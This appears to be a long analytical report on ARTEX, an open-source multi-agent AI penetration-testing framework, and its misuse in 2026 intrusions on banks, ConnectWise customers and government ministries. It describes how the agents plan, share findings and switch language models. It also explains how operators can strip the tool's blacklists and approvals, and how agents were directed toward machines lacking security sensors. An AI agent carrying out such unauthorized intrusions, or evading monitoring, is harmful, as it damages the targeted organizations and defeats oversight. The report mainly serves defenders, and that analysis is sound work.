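ARTEX was free for anyone to download. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on July 26, 2026, on GitHub, a website where programmers share source code (Lazzaroni, *ARTEX : tout savoir sur cette IA de cyberattaque*, 2026). According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the developer intended it for authorized testing within a defined scope, the list of systems a customer has agreed to let the tester attack. Malicious use began in August at the latest.

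Within ten weeks, an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub users had starred the project. Lazzaroni credits the estimate to Censys, a company that scans the internet and catalogues the machines connected to it. Censys published *ARTEX: Agentic Asbestos* (2026) in November. A star is a public bookmark that takes one click. Neither starring a program nor running it requires the other, so the number is a better measure of interest than of use.

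Autumn-27 released ARTEX under the AGPL-3.0 licence, which lets anyone run, copy and change the program. Anyone who distributes a changed version, or lets others use one over a network, must also share its source code. The licence does not restrict what people use the program for. Licences that forbid particular uses do not meet the usual definition of open source, and a group that already breaks computer-crime laws would be unlikely to obey one.

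The same developer had earlier written ScopeSentry, a program that maps an organization's systems and looks for flaws in them. ScopeSentry covers roughly the reconnaissance stage of an intrusion, and ARTEX automates the later stages as well. According to Lazzaroni, ScopeSentry is well known among Chinese security specialists. That is not evidence that the developer was involved with Vapor Panda. Autumn-27 denied involvement in the first reported attacks when withdrawing the public project in October.

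Professional testers had good reasons to want such a tool. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues) compared ten professionals, six existing AI agents and the researchers' own framework, ARTEMIS, on a university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS is unrelated to ARTEX, but it also divides the work among several agents. It came second overall, behind one of the professionals. Dividing the work may partly explain that result, though the choice of language model matters too.

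### From a goal to a command

The fullest public descriptions of ARTEX's design date from October and November 2026, so they may include features that the July release did not have. One is the sales page for a third-party manual, SouthStone Publications' *ARTEX AI Penetration Testing Framework Agent* (2026), which covers version 0.3.15. A version number below 1 usually means the developer does not yet consider the program finished.

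The operator uses a web console to give ARTEX a target and a goal in ordinary language. For example, a tester at the fisheries ministry might ask it to check whether an outsider can read fishing permit applications. A main agent coordinates the work. Planner agents split the goal into tasks, and worker agents carry them out.

One language model can fill all of these roles if the program sends it different instructions for each. An operator can change how the work is divided by editing the agents' roles and prompts in the console's settings. The agents run on ordinary commercial and open-weight models, though the FBI calls them "super intelligence (SI)" agents.

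A worker's task might be to list the services running on the permit server. The worker repeats the usual agent loop until it finishes the task, mostly using familiar tools. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) notes that frameworks like this use free programs such as Nmap, a network scanner that administrators and testers have used since the 1990s.

When the worker finishes, a planner uses the result to choose the next tasks. If the permit server is fully patched, the planner can drop that route and send the worker to the login page instead. The planner tracks the goal and the remaining routes while workers handle the details. An agent working alone can also change course, but it has to do so while working through its own long record of attempts. Several workers can also follow different routes at once. In Vapor Panda's campaign, according to KIberblick, the agents tried web applications,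 cloud accounts, mail and VPNs in parallel.

ARTEX leaves many traces because it tries many routes. The FBI describes its traffic as "forensically noisy" and likely to set off alerts, but warns that the attack may reach its goal before defenders can coordinate a response. An authorized tester has less reason to worry about noise, because the customer knows about the test, and some customers want to find out whether their staff notice it.

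Cisco Talos found that ARTEX needs relatively little input from the operator once a task has started. The console also has a chat page, where an operator can save the agents a lot of work by giving them information they lack.

### The shared graph

Because the work is divided, each worker sees only its own task and may spend an hour looking for something that another has already found. ARTEX deals with this by recording what the agents learn in a graph that all of them can read.

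A graph here is a set of items and the connections between them. The items might be a server, a website and a user account, with connections showing that the website runs on the server and that the account can log in to the website. Cisco Talos lists assets, findings and progress among the graph's contents. SouthStone Publications distinguishes a shared asset graph from an "exploration graph", which, judging by the name, records the routes the agents have considered or tried.

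Suppose the fisheries ministry has authorized a test of its public website and the portal where boat owners apply for permits. One worker examines the website while another examines the portal. The second worker needs the format of the portal's user names, so it has started comparing the error messages that different guesses produce.

The first worker, meanwhile, reads a help page for boat owners, which explains that an owner's user name is the boat's registration number, displayed on every hull. This is of no use to the worker examining the website, but it goes into the graph with a connection to the portal. A planner sees it there, cancels the guessing and has the second worker check whether the portal limits the number of wrong passwords for one account. The portal has no limit, so the tester can now report that anyone standing in the harbour can collect user names and try any number of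 passwords. Neither worker had enough information to identify this weakness alone. The ministry can fix it by limiting attempts and requiring a second login factor.

Workers can also record failures in the graph. If a third worker finds that the staff mail page requires a second factor, it can mark that route as closed, so no other worker needs to try passwords there.

The graph can also reduce how much text the models have to read. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, ten workers that start with empty records and take ten steps each read a total of 550,000 tokens, compared with about five million for one agent that takes all 100 steps. The actual reduction is smaller, because each worker also needs some background from the graph, and the planners keep rereading the graph as it grows. A long test of a large network could easily use more tokens on planning than on the work itself.

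A shared record also spreads mistakes. If a worker wrongly records a successful login, planners may build a dozen tasks on access that does not exist. ARTEX has some protection against this. According to SouthStone Publications, an operator can trace a finding from the agent's original intention through the command and the server's recorded response to a proof, a verification and a retest. These checks catch the error only if they use new evidence, because a second agent that only rereads the first one's conclusion will probably agree with it.

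Cisco Talos reports that PentAGI, another testing framework, offers a similar view by displaying the whole chain of an attack as a graph in a web page. Talos found more than 700 copies of PentAGI reachable from the internet. Hephaestus, the private framework that attackers used in Southeast Asia, is a command-line program that its operators can control through Telegram. HexStrike AI adds security tools to an agent that the user already has, such as Claude Code. The basic idea of ARTEX therefore already existed, and Autumn-27 contributed a free version with a console from which one person could follow all the agents.

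### Connecting a language model and adding tools

To connect ARTEX to a commercial language model, the operator normally opens an account with a provider and enters an access key, a long password that identifies the account and lets the provider bill it. ARTEX works with models from several American and Chinese companies, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek. Attackers came to use DeepSeek most. An operator with enough computing power can instead run an open-weight model without a provider.

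The model never contacts the target itself, so the ministry's logs show only the address of the controller or of whatever machine the operator uses to disguise it. But the model's provider receives the text of each request, which can include server names, error messages and passwords that the agents have found. This raises a question of confidentiality in authorized tests, because the customer may not have agreed to share its weaknesses with an AI company. It also means that someone else could read an attacker's requests during an attack.

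ARTEX can store settings for several models, with limits for each, and switch to another if one stops responding. SouthStone Publications lists this "failover" among the functions its manual covers. Failover saves a tester from losing a night's work to an outage. It could also let an attacker who has lost an account with one provider continue with another company's model. The new model would not have to start over, because the findings are in the graph.

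Operators can add tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Before MCP, programmers generally had to write a separate connection between each tool and each language model application, so five applications and 20 tools could require 100 connections. With MCP, each application and each tool has to implement the standard only once, for a total of 25 implementations.

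ARTEX reaches the tool through a small program called an MCP server. When ARTEX connects, the server sends a list of its tools that describes in ordinary language what each does and what information it needs. ARTEX can include these descriptions in the text it sends to the model. If the model replies with a request to use one of the tools, ARTEX passes the request to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. Adding a tool this way doesn't require retraining the model or rewriting ARTEX.

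A tester might use this to connect the ministry's inventory of computers, so the agents can look up who is responsible for a machine. Attackers can connect other services and data. Cisco Talos has seen attack frameworks use databases of leaked passwords, services that solve the puzzles websites use to block bots, and networks that route traffic through home internet connections to hide its origin. New passwords and a second login factor protect accounts whose old passwords have leaked. The puzzles are a weaker defense, and websites should not rely on them to protect accounts.

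### Controls for authorized tests

An automated tester can accidentally do real damage. It may follow a link from the ministry's website to somebody else's server, or crash an old database by sending it too many requests. SouthStone Publications lists four controls in ARTEX that can prevent this: interception rules, asset blacklists, behaviour constraints and human approvals.

In software of this kind, an interception rule usually checks actions before they run and blocks any that match a pattern, such as a command that deletes files. An asset blacklist names the machines the agents must leave alone. Behaviour constraints limit how the agents work, for example by requiring them to avoid heavy traffic during office hours. Human approval makes an agent wait for the operator to agree to a particular step.

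A control is more reliable when the program enforces it than when it exists only as a sentence in the model's instructions. If the program blocks connections to blacklisted servers, the block applies regardless of what the model outputs. With a written instruction, models sometimes overlook it, especially in a long text, or misjudge whether it applies.

A blacklist also protects only the systems a tester knows to put on it. The fisheries ministry's permit portal, for example, might send boat owners to a payment company's server, which the ministry has no right to let anyone attack. A tester who did not know about that server would leave it unprotected. A list of permitted systems is safer, because if the tester forgets an entry, the agents only skip a machine they should have tested. Contracts for penetration tests normally define the scope with such a list.

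Requiring approval for every action would defeat the purpose of the tool. Three workers, each acting every ten seconds, would produce 1,080 requests an hour, and an operator would soon approve them without reading. Approval makes more sense for the few steps that could cause harm or are hard to undo, such as changing a password or running a command on a live server.

ARTEX also keeps records of tool runs, network traffic and exchanges with the language model. A tester can view them in the console and use them to show a customer what happened and why. If the ministry's mail server fails during a test, the records can help establish whether an agent caused it. Investigators can use the same records when an attacker leaves the controller open to the internet, as Trent reports Vapor Panda's operator intermittently did.

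All of these controls depend on an honest operator. The person who runs ARTEX writes the blacklist, sets the rules and answers approval requests, so an attacker can leave the list empty and switch the approvals off. The published descriptions include no step in which ARTEX checks that the target's owner has agreed to a test, and a contract would be hard for a program to verify.

Before scanning a website, some commercial scanning services require the customer to prove control of it, for instance by placing a code on one of its pages. They can enforce this because the scanner runs on their own computers. ARTEX runs on the operator's computer and its source code is open, so anyone with some programming skill could delete such a check and rebuild the program. They could also remove approvals in the same way, even if a version of ARTEX did not let the operator switch them off in the console.

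The restrictions an attacker cannot remove are therefore outside ARTEX. A model provider can refuse requests or close an account, but only if the operator depends on a hosted model. The target's owner can install patches and require a second login factor.

### What the operator still has to supply

ARTEX has no built-in language model and no built-in software for controlling the machines its agents have compromised. Such software, which security specialists call "command and control", keeps in contact with backdoors on the victims' machines, sends them orders and collects the results. Cobalt Strike is largely a command-and-control program.

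ARTEX doesn't include a backdoor or a tool for controlling one. An agent can still do a lot without them. For example, if a flaw in a web server lets an outsider run commands, the agent can use the flaw again for each new command. But that access ends when the owner installs the patch, so an attacker who wants to return later needs a backdoor and a way to control it.

Operators have supplemented ARTEX with different tools. Cisco Talos found it on servers alongside two remote-control tools, VShell and AdaptixC2, and GoPhish, which sends simulated phishing emails to test an organization's staff. ARTEX's agents may be able to use such programs directly, because MCP lets an operator add any compatible tool server. Vapor Panda installed the BLOODALCHEMY backdoor. A backdoor eventually has to contact its controller, so defenders may still be able to stop it by blocking unfamiliar outgoing connections.

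It is less clear how much skill an operator needs. The FBI warns that ARTEX enables people with "minimal technical expertise" to run complex intrusions against several targets at once, but Lazzaroni writes that ARTEX's success depends on the model, the target's defenses and what the operator already knows. Both can be right, because stating a goal takes little skill, while choosing a worthwhile target and recognizing a false success take more. Somebody also has to install the program and keep it running, and the SouthStone manual's troubleshooting appendix suggests that this sometimes causes problems.

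None of this was much of an obstacle for Vapor Panda, which already had a backdoor and years of practice in breaking into networks. According to KIberblick, CrowdStrike stressed that such a system can be assembled largely from public components and subscriptions to language models.

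## The first attacks with ARTEX, August to October 2026

Security companies disclosed two cases of attacks with ARTEX before the Vapor Panda report. On October 7, CrowdStrike reported that an attacker it could not identify had stolen data from South Korean financial institutions. On October 21, Microsoft reported that a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state had used ARTEX against hundreds of organizations, including customers of the American software company ConnectWise.

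### The South Korean financial institutions

The attacker broke into several institutions between late September and early October, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The article covers a data breach at KB Kookmin Bank and cyberattacks on Shinhan Bank and Hana Bank, but it is unclear whether Shinhan and Hana also lost data. The FBI later said the attacker stole the personal information of about 67,000 people.

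The FBI calls the attacks "financially motivated". It mentions no money missing from accounts, but a bank's customer data is also worth money. A fraudster who knows a customer's name, phone number and loan can call and pose as the bank. The Korea Times also lists marketplaces for stolen Korean data among its subjects. An intelligence service might want the same records to find officials in debt, so the type of data alone does not establish the motive.

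CrowdStrike analysed the attacker's infrastructure and sessions with AI coding tools, and found personal details that point to a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province, according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026). AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) names the tools as ARTEX and Anthropic's Claude Code. Records from a coding tool can be unusually revealing because a person may use the same tool for attacks and private projects.

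CrowdStrike still attributed the attacks to an "unknown threat actor". *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company could not confirm that the 26-year-old was behind them. The details could belong to someone who had sold the attacker an account or rented the same server earlier. Even a confirmed name would not show whether the person was working alone. ARTEX also makes it harder to match an intrusion to a known group, because it is free and leaves similar traces whoever runs it.

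Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning denied any knowledge of the incidents, according to a Reuters report cited in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026).

South Korean banks responded by promising to spend more on AI-powered security. On October 22, Moon (2026) reported in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* that CrowdStrike thought AI had equipped the hacker but weak security had let the hacker in. The two explanations are compatible, because an agent can only use flaws that exist but can look for them in places that a person would skip.

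A bank might have its mobile app tested every year but also run a portal for loan brokers that a contractor built eight years ago. Both give access to the same customer records. A human attacker with a week would probably start with the app, while a team of agents can try both, along with a hundred other systems. The FBI considers ARTEX particularly good at finding such neglected systems. The bank can protect itself by listing everything it has on the internet, switching off what it no longer needs and testing the rest as strictly as the app. An AI-powered security product will not protect the portal unless someone has connected the two.

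### How a backup service opened a way to its customers

Microsoft described the other case in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), where it calls the group Storm-0940. Microsoft uses "Storm" for groups it is still studying and may later give a permanent name. Kapko (2026) reports in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* that Microsoft found the group had been active since 2021 and had used ARTEX since at least September 2026. The group's targets included governments, arms and semiconductor companies, law firms and think tanks.

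ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, companies that run other organizations' computer systems. Its Cloud Backup product copies the data organizations keep in Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace so they can restore it after a loss.

If the fisheries ministry from the earlier example kept its mail in Microsoft 365, a backup program would have to read every mailbox, usually at night, when nobody is there to log in. An administrator would therefore approve the program once through OAuth, a standard that lets the ministry authorize a program without giving it anyone's password. The program would then sign in under its own identity, using a credential that its maker holds.

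Cloud Backup serves many customers through the same application identities. Each customer has its own tenant, a separate area inside Microsoft's cloud, but the maker's credential works in every tenant that has approved the application. A thief who obtains the credential can do whatever the backup program can do in all of those tenants. Requiring a hardware key from every clerk at the ministry would not prevent this, because the thief logs in as the application.

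Storm-0940 took over the identities of several ConnectWise applications and used them to sign in to customers' tenants, according to Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*. Coker, Greig and Kapko do not explain how the group obtained the credentials. Microsoft has denied that a flaw in its products was responsible.

A software maker can reduce the risk by keeping such credentials in hardware that does not release them and by replacing them regularly. Customers can remove applications they no longer use, grant the others only the permissions they need, and set alerts for applications that sign in from unfamiliar networks. Such an alert might have worked here, since the agents kept using the same range of internet addresses. Microsoft also used addresses to identify the group, matching those ConnectWise had published with ones from its own investigations. The match is good evidence of a shared operation,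 but weaker evidence if the addresses belong to a provider with many customers.

ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity on October 15. Two days later it discovered the unauthorized access to its application identities and took Cloud Backup and two other services offline, which cut off thousands of service providers. It began restoring the services in phases on October 21. The company found no sign that the attackers had compromised the stored backups, but it was still checking whether they had read data in customers' tenants.

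### Access that outlasts the stolen credential

In some tenants, after signing in, the agents explored the directory of users and groups, changed privileged roles, and added new credentials to applications. Any credential added at the fisheries ministry would have let the attacker return even after ConnectWise replaced the stolen one.

Microsoft warned that such changes can "remain active as a backdoor" (Burke, 2026, *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*). This kind of backdoor involves no malicious software on the victim's computers, so an endpoint sensor has nothing there to detect. The evidence is in the cloud service's settings and logs. Administrators have to review every application's credentials, delete any that nobody can account for, and undo unexplained role changes. ConnectWise held training sessions on this every two hours, day and night.

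Storm-0940 has used the same method before to copy email and other data from Microsoft 365. Dustin Bolander, who runs a company that makes software for managing Microsoft 365, told Burke he believed some customers had not yet noticed the intruders. He gave no count, and his company sells to the service providers he was warning, but the method makes his suspicion plausible.

### 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute

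The clearest figures on the group's speed come from a failed password-guessing campaign. In the four days ending October 14, Storm-0940 tried passwords on 327 Microsoft accounts at eight organizations. Kapko reports more than 151,000 failed attempts, with a peak of 2,900 in one minute. None succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, so the group did not get into ConnectWise this way.

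The attempts averaged only about 26 per minute over the four days. More than 111,000 of the failures came on October 11. Greig quotes Microsoft's finding that nearly 98 percent of the activity was lockout responses, which an account gives after too many wrong guesses. A locked account normally rejects even the correct password, so if the percentage applies to all 151,000 attempts, only about 3,000 of them, or nine per account, could have tested a password.

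Part of the campaign was ordinary password spraying, but the group also made more than 1,000 failed attempts on each of 48 accounts. If the agents ran this part, they wasted most of their effort and produced many warning signs. Lockouts limited the guessing, and a second login factor would have protected an account even if a guess had been right.

Microsoft gave the same rate for the ConnectWise attack, writing that the group had reached more than 2,250 tenants "at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute". At that rate, one attempt on each of 2,250 tenants would take about 47 seconds. The two operations may have peaked at the same rate, or Microsoft may have reused the figure from the failed campaign. Either way, the rate is weak evidence of what AI contributed, because an ordinary script could also reach it.

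### What the agents added

Microsoft found that in multiple cases the attackers took less than three hours to gain privileged access after first targeting an organization. It also said that "the majority of the targeting wasn't successful", although the group obtained lasting privileged access at "many organizations". It did not give a number for either the failed or the successful attempts. The three-hour figure therefore applies only to some of the successful attacks, and is weak evidence of how long a typical attack took or how likely it was to work.

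The time also depends on what access the attackers had when they started. Attackers who already hold the credential of an approved backup application have finished the hardest part of the intrusion. The same speed would be more impressive against an organization with no such connection, but Microsoft's figure does not separate the two cases. The short time is a problem for defenders in both. An attack on the fisheries ministry that began at seven on a Friday evening could be over by ten, and the person who would decide whether to suspend an application would have gone home. The ministry would therefore need a rule that automatically suspends an application when it starts changing administrators' roles.

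The security company Huntress examined the ConnectWise attack in its own customers' records. Its *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes the activity as scripted tooling steered by an operator, which Huntress considers consistent with Microsoft's account of an AI agent. This is fairly weak evidence of an agent, because a person with a good script could leave much the same timing and order of requests in the login records.

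In October, the cloud security company Wiz saw an attacker use ARTEX against several IT and software companies. The attacker's infrastructure and methods overlapped with Storm-0940's. IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026) summarizes the findings. Within minutes of first contact, the agent downloaded the code a website sends to visitors' browsers, along with configuration files and technical documentation. It then looked for ways to bypass the login and reach customer data.

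Unlike a script that only downloads the same files, a language model can read them and work out which part of an unfamiliar application is worth attacking. Software companies can limit what it can read by removing internal documentation and debugging files from public servers. They should also keep passwords and keys out of any code that reaches a browser, and make the server check permissions on every request, because a working check blocks unauthorized requests even from an attacker who fully understands the application.

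Like ConnectWise, software companies are attractive targets because one of them can give attackers a way to reach many customers. However, Wiz described only attempts, and an overlap in methods does not prove that Storm-0940 made all of them.

### What the figure of 2,250 tenants counts

The number 2,250 has circulated with two different meanings. In its notice of November 13, the FBI wrote that the ConnectWise compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", which suggests that the attackers got into the cloud accounts of that many organizations. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a November 19 reprint of the notice, instead states that the compromise "resulted in attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 downstream tenants".

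The reprint doesn't mention the change. The FBI probably corrected its notice before the site reprinted it, since the reprint credits the text to the FBI and the surrounding sentences are almost identical. A local news site would also have little reason to make such a specific change.

The evidence supports the later wording. In October, Burke, Coker and Tom's Hardware all reported Microsoft's figure as attempted sign-ins. Microsoft did not disclose how many attempts succeeded, and said that even a successful sign-in does not necessarily mean the attackers viewed or stole data. The misunderstanding may have started with Microsoft's statement that the group had used ARTEX to "reach" the tenants, which could mean either contacting them or getting in.

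Huntress saw sign-in activity from the attackers' infrastructure at more than 1,000 tenants, and more than 300 of those sign-ins appeared to succeed. This is the only count of apparent successes in this coverage. Huntress analyst Jonathan Semon told Burke that in some of the 300 cases the tenant did not have the ConnectWise application, so a "success" did not always give the attackers access to anything.

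| What happened | Number of tenants | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted sign-ins | more than 2,250 | Microsoft |
| Sign-in activity in Huntress's data | more than 1,000 | Huntress |
| Sign-ins that appeared to succeed in Huntress's data | more than 300 | Huntress |
| Confirmed access to data | not disclosed | |

Applying Huntress's success rate of roughly 30 percent to Microsoft's total of 2,250 tenants gives about 675. That estimate is unreliable because Huntress sees only part of the attack, its customers may differ from the other targets, and the estimate includes sign-ins that led to no further activity. A reasonable guess is that the attackers gained some access to a few hundred tenants, but no one has published evidence that all 2,250 were compromised.

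### Who was using ARTEX by October 21

In less than three months, an apparent criminal and a group aligned with the Chinese state both used the same free program to steal data or gain the access needed to steal it. ARTEX may have let the South Korean attacker work without colleagues. If CrowdStrike's suspect did act alone, one person with a testing program and a coding tool broke into several financial institutions within a few weeks. Storm-0940 already had years of experience, and ARTEX let it work on more targets at once. Unlike the earlier AI-run intrusions, its campaign combined a freely available tool with successful break-ins at many organizations.

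Both cases are linked to China, but using ARTEX is poor evidence of where an attacker comes from. Coker notes that its interface is in English by default and can switch to Korean, Mandarin, Spanish or Japanese. Microsoft had seen attackers from several regions using it. IntelFusions says it appeared in attacks on Japanese companies in October, and Greig reports that the security company Zscaler had found ARTEX attacks on dozens of industries in several countries.

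Igor Tsyganskiy, an executive vice president at Microsoft, wrote on October 21 that a wave of AI-driven attacks had been under way since early October and that the ConnectWise attack was "one of many". Vapor Panda had started its own campaign on October 17, the day ConnectWise shut down its backup service.

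## Vapor Panda's campaign from October 17: how it was seen and whom it targeted

OverWatch, CrowdStrike's threat-hunting team, searches data from customers' Falcon sensors for intruders that automatic alerts have missed. Bot Mutiny reports that from October 17 the team saw attacks coming from a single ARTEX controller, the server on which Vapor Panda's operator ran the agents. The server intermittently exposed the attackers' tools, target files and agent transcripts to the internet. CrowdStrike recovered some of the transcripts, so it had evidence from the attackers' side as well as from customers' machines.

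### What each kind of evidence can establish

The tools on an attacker's server show what the attacker was able to do, but not whether the attacker used them on anyone. An unusual tool, or a common one configured unusually, can also link the server to earlier break-ins.

A target file shows only what the attacker intended, but its form can also indicate how the targets were chosen. A list of ministries with notes beside them suggests that a person picked them, while thousands of addresses that all run the same program suggest that a scanner found them.

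Transcripts contain the most detail, but some parts are more reliable than others. The operator's instructions are good evidence of what the operator wanted. A server's reply, if preserved word for word, is good evidence of what the agent reached. The agent's own summary is the least reliable part.

Sensor records can help check such summaries. Suppose a transcript shows an agent logging in to the fisheries ministry's file server at 15:04 China Standard Time, and the server's sensor recorded a login at 07:04 Universal Time, which is the same minute. A few such matches would show that the agent got in and that this controller was behind the intrusion. They would also make the rest of the transcript more believable, including the parts about organizations that have no sensor.

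The instruction to look for machines without Falcon, which Trent quotes, came during an attack on a pharmaceutical company that had the sensor on some of its machines. The agents then concentrated their work on the machines without it, where CrowdStrike would have seen least, so a transcript may be the only record of what they did there. Installing sensors on every server, including old internal ones, would leave attackers no unmonitored servers to use.

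The server was exposed only intermittently, so the transcripts may also be incomplete. If the logs stayed on the disk, a single exposure near the end could have revealed everything from the preceding days. Anything the operator deleted between exposures would be missing, and CrowdStrike might be unable to tell how much was lost.

### What one controller leaves unseen

Several people could have shared the campaign's single controller or taken turns at it. CrowdStrike's remark about what ARTEX enables referred to "a small team". Trent writes of one operator running the whole campaign, as does iGuRu.gr's *VAPOR PANDA και ARTEX* (2026), a Greek analysis of the case, but Bot Mutiny and Zorz say only that CrowdStrike counted one controller. The number of people affects how impressive the campaign is. Attacking 200 organizations in 11 days means about 18 new ones a day, a lot for one person to supervise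 but only three each for a team of six.

The group may also have run other controllers that outsiders could not access, or carried out some intrusions by hand. Once the agents had installed a backdoor, another member of the group could have taken over from a different server, so the controller's records might end just as the spying began.

Other attackers were active at the same time. CrowdStrike told Kapko that it had observed roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and already 126 in October. That is fewer than the number of organizations in Vapor Panda's campaign alone, so CrowdStrike evidently does not count one attack per organization. Microsoft has since named other Chinese and North Korean groups that use ARTEX, according to Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon*. An organization that finds traces of ARTEX in its October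 logs therefore can't assume that Vapor Panda left them.

### October 17 to early December

CrowdStrike saw attacks from this controller starting on Saturday, October 17, but some of the groundwork was much older. Zorz reports that, for the attack on a Greek government entity, the operator gave an agent a 2022 copy of the directory from the entity's mail server, and a key for its remote-access network that the operator said came from an email leak in May 2024. This material was collected long before ARTEX existed. Vapor Panda may have stolen it or received it from someone else.

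The 11-day window ended on October 27, counting both the first and last day. CrowdStrike published its findings on October 29, and Kapko wrote the next day that the campaign "remains active". CrowdStrike's figures, including the count of more than 200 organizations, therefore cover only part of the campaign and leave out any organizations the group attacked after October 27.

Publication made it harder to keep counting, because an operator who reads that a server has been leaking transcripts will presumably close it or move to another. But waiting would have left other organizations without a warning while the attacks continued. Trent and Baros (2026) still used the October figures five weeks later, when they wrote about the campaign on December 2 in *Grèce : des pirates liés à la Chine ont lu les e-mails*. Neither gave an end date for the campaign.

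### The targets

CrowdStrike identified most of the organizations only by type and region. The Hacker News has the fullest list, and Bot Mutiny adds which ministries CrowdStrike considered compromised. In the table, "targeted" means the published accounts give no outcome.

| Region or country | Organizations | What CrowdStrike reported |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America | Foreign ministries of two countries | Confirmed compromise, with extensive intrusions |
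| Central America | Foreign ministry | Likely compromise, if this is the third ministry discussed below |
| Asia | Foreign ministry | Targeted |
| Middle East | Interior ministry | Confirmed compromise |
| Middle East | One or more foreign ministries | Targeted |
| Greece | Government entity | Confirmed compromise |
| Unnamed European country | Foreign ministry, presidency and prime minister's office; defense, justice, finance and intelligence bodies | Targeted |
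| Elsewhere in Europe, or the same countries | Government bodies | Password spraying or credential scanning |
| United States | 19 organizations in pharmaceuticals, semiconductors, defense, nuclear and finance | Targeted as a group; confirmed compromise of pharmaceutical companies, which may be among the 19 |
| United States | Think tanks | Password spraying or credential scanning |
| United States and Belgium | Telecommunications providers | Confirmed compromise, according to Baros |
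| Philippines | Telecommunications provider | Targeted |

Bot Mutiny reports that the group likely compromised a third foreign ministry besides the two in Latin America. The Central American ministry on The Hacker News' list is the best candidate, but it could be the Asian one. The general summary of targets includes foreign ministries in the Middle East, but the detailed list has only the interior ministry for that region.

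The telecommunications companies are the least certain of the confirmed cases. Baros includes those in the United States and Belgium among the confirmed victims, while The Hacker News lists them only as targets. Baros's version fits CrowdStrike's total of nine organizations with confirmed activity after a break-in. One company in each country, the four government victims and the two pharmaceutical companies that KIberblick describes would make eight.

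It is also unclear how far the attackers got with the unnamed European government. Kapko includes its presidency and its prime minister's office in a list of "targets and confirmed victims" without distinguishing targets from victims. Having a presidency rules out monarchies such as Belgium and Spain, but the country could still be one of many others, including Greece. CrowdStrike described the Greek entity separately, which suggests that the unnamed government is not Greece's but does not prove it.

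At least 12 organizations, in addition to the nine confirmed victims, faced credential scanning or password spraying. Credential scanning usually means searching websites and files for exposed passwords and keys. An organization can run the same search on itself and should replace any passwords or keys it finds, since deleting them does not help if somebody has already copied them.

The public descriptions cover roughly 50 organizations in about ten countries, whereas CrowdStrike counted more than 200 organizations in at least 14, so around three quarters of the targets have not been described. The Hacker News calls the targets it lists "notable", so they are probably not typical of the rest. A foreign ministry is more likely to be listed than a small company whose server the agents happened to try. KIberblick notes that Germany, Austria and Switzerland do not appear in the report, but with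 so many targets undescribed, this is only weak evidence that organizations there were not targeted.

### The attacks on Greek ministries

On November 3, Bot Mutiny listed as an open question whether any government would confirm an intrusion in the campaign. Greece has since come close to doing so. News of attacks on its foreign and justice ministries broke on November 30. The next day Michalis Bletsas, head of the country's National Cybersecurity Authority, told the broadcaster SKAI that the Foreign Ministry's attacker appeared to be "a Chinese group known in our field", according to ProtoThema's *Greek Foreign Ministry cyberattack linked to known Chinese hacker group* (2026).

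Bletsas did not name the group in the remarks that ProtoThema quotes. Rethemnos News, a local Greek site, names Vapor Panda, citing information from the broadcaster Euronews. Euronews' *Греция* (2026) is cautious in its headline, reporting that Bletsas said Chinese hackers "may" have attacked the two ministries. iGuRu.gr warned that the attacks do not neatly match CrowdStrike's "Greek government entity", though it admitted being tempted to connect them.

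The best evidence for the connection is how the Greek government learned of the intrusion. Baros, citing the newspaper Kathimerini, writes that a third party warned the government that hackers were reading Foreign Ministry mailboxes. According to iGuRu.gr, Greek media identified the third party as CrowdStrike, which had come across exposed files. An open ARTEX controller would explain both the files and the warning, and CrowdStrike had also described attackers reading mailboxes at a Greek entity.

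Baros describes the old keys from CrowdStrike's report as the way into the ministries. That should not count as additional evidence, because Baros seems to assume that the ministries are the entity CrowdStrike described. CrowdStrike also described only one entity, while the Greek reports concern two ministries. The entity is probably the Foreign Ministry. The case for the Justice Ministry is weaker because the warning concerned Foreign Ministry mailboxes.

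Accounts of the damage differ mainly in tone. Carassava (2026) reports in *China-Linked Hackers Breached Greece's Foreign Ministry, Cyber Chief Says* that the attackers accessed data on Greek diplomats and staff. IANS's *Chinese hacking group suspected in cyberattacks on Greek ministries* (2026) cites a report by the Athens outlet Directus that they entered the unclassified system that carries official correspondence between diplomats. Government sources say the classified network was untouched. According to Baros, a government spokesman said the cybersecurity authority had found "nothing worrying", although it was still unknown how long the attackers had been inside or whether they had taken anything.

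Strangers reading diplomats' mail is hard to reconcile with "nothing worrying." Diplomats discuss a lot in unclassified messages, including whom they are meeting and what they expect from a negotiation. An intelligence service can also use a staff list to choose whom to approach and whose name to put on a convincing fake email.

Bletsas told SKAI that such hackers mainly want "to cause public concern". That would be a strange aim for the intrusion Baros describes, because people who want to alarm the public usually make sure it notices. The attackers demanded no ransom, encrypted no files and offered no data for sale, and quietly reading mailboxes for as long as possible is ordinary espionage.

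### What the selection suggests

Foreign ministries are the clearest pattern in the list. Their mail can reveal a government's negotiating position before talks start and its private opinion of other governments, and it often contains messages those governments sent in confidence. Interior ministries typically oversee the police and often hold records of identity documents and border crossings, which can help an intelligence service track people.

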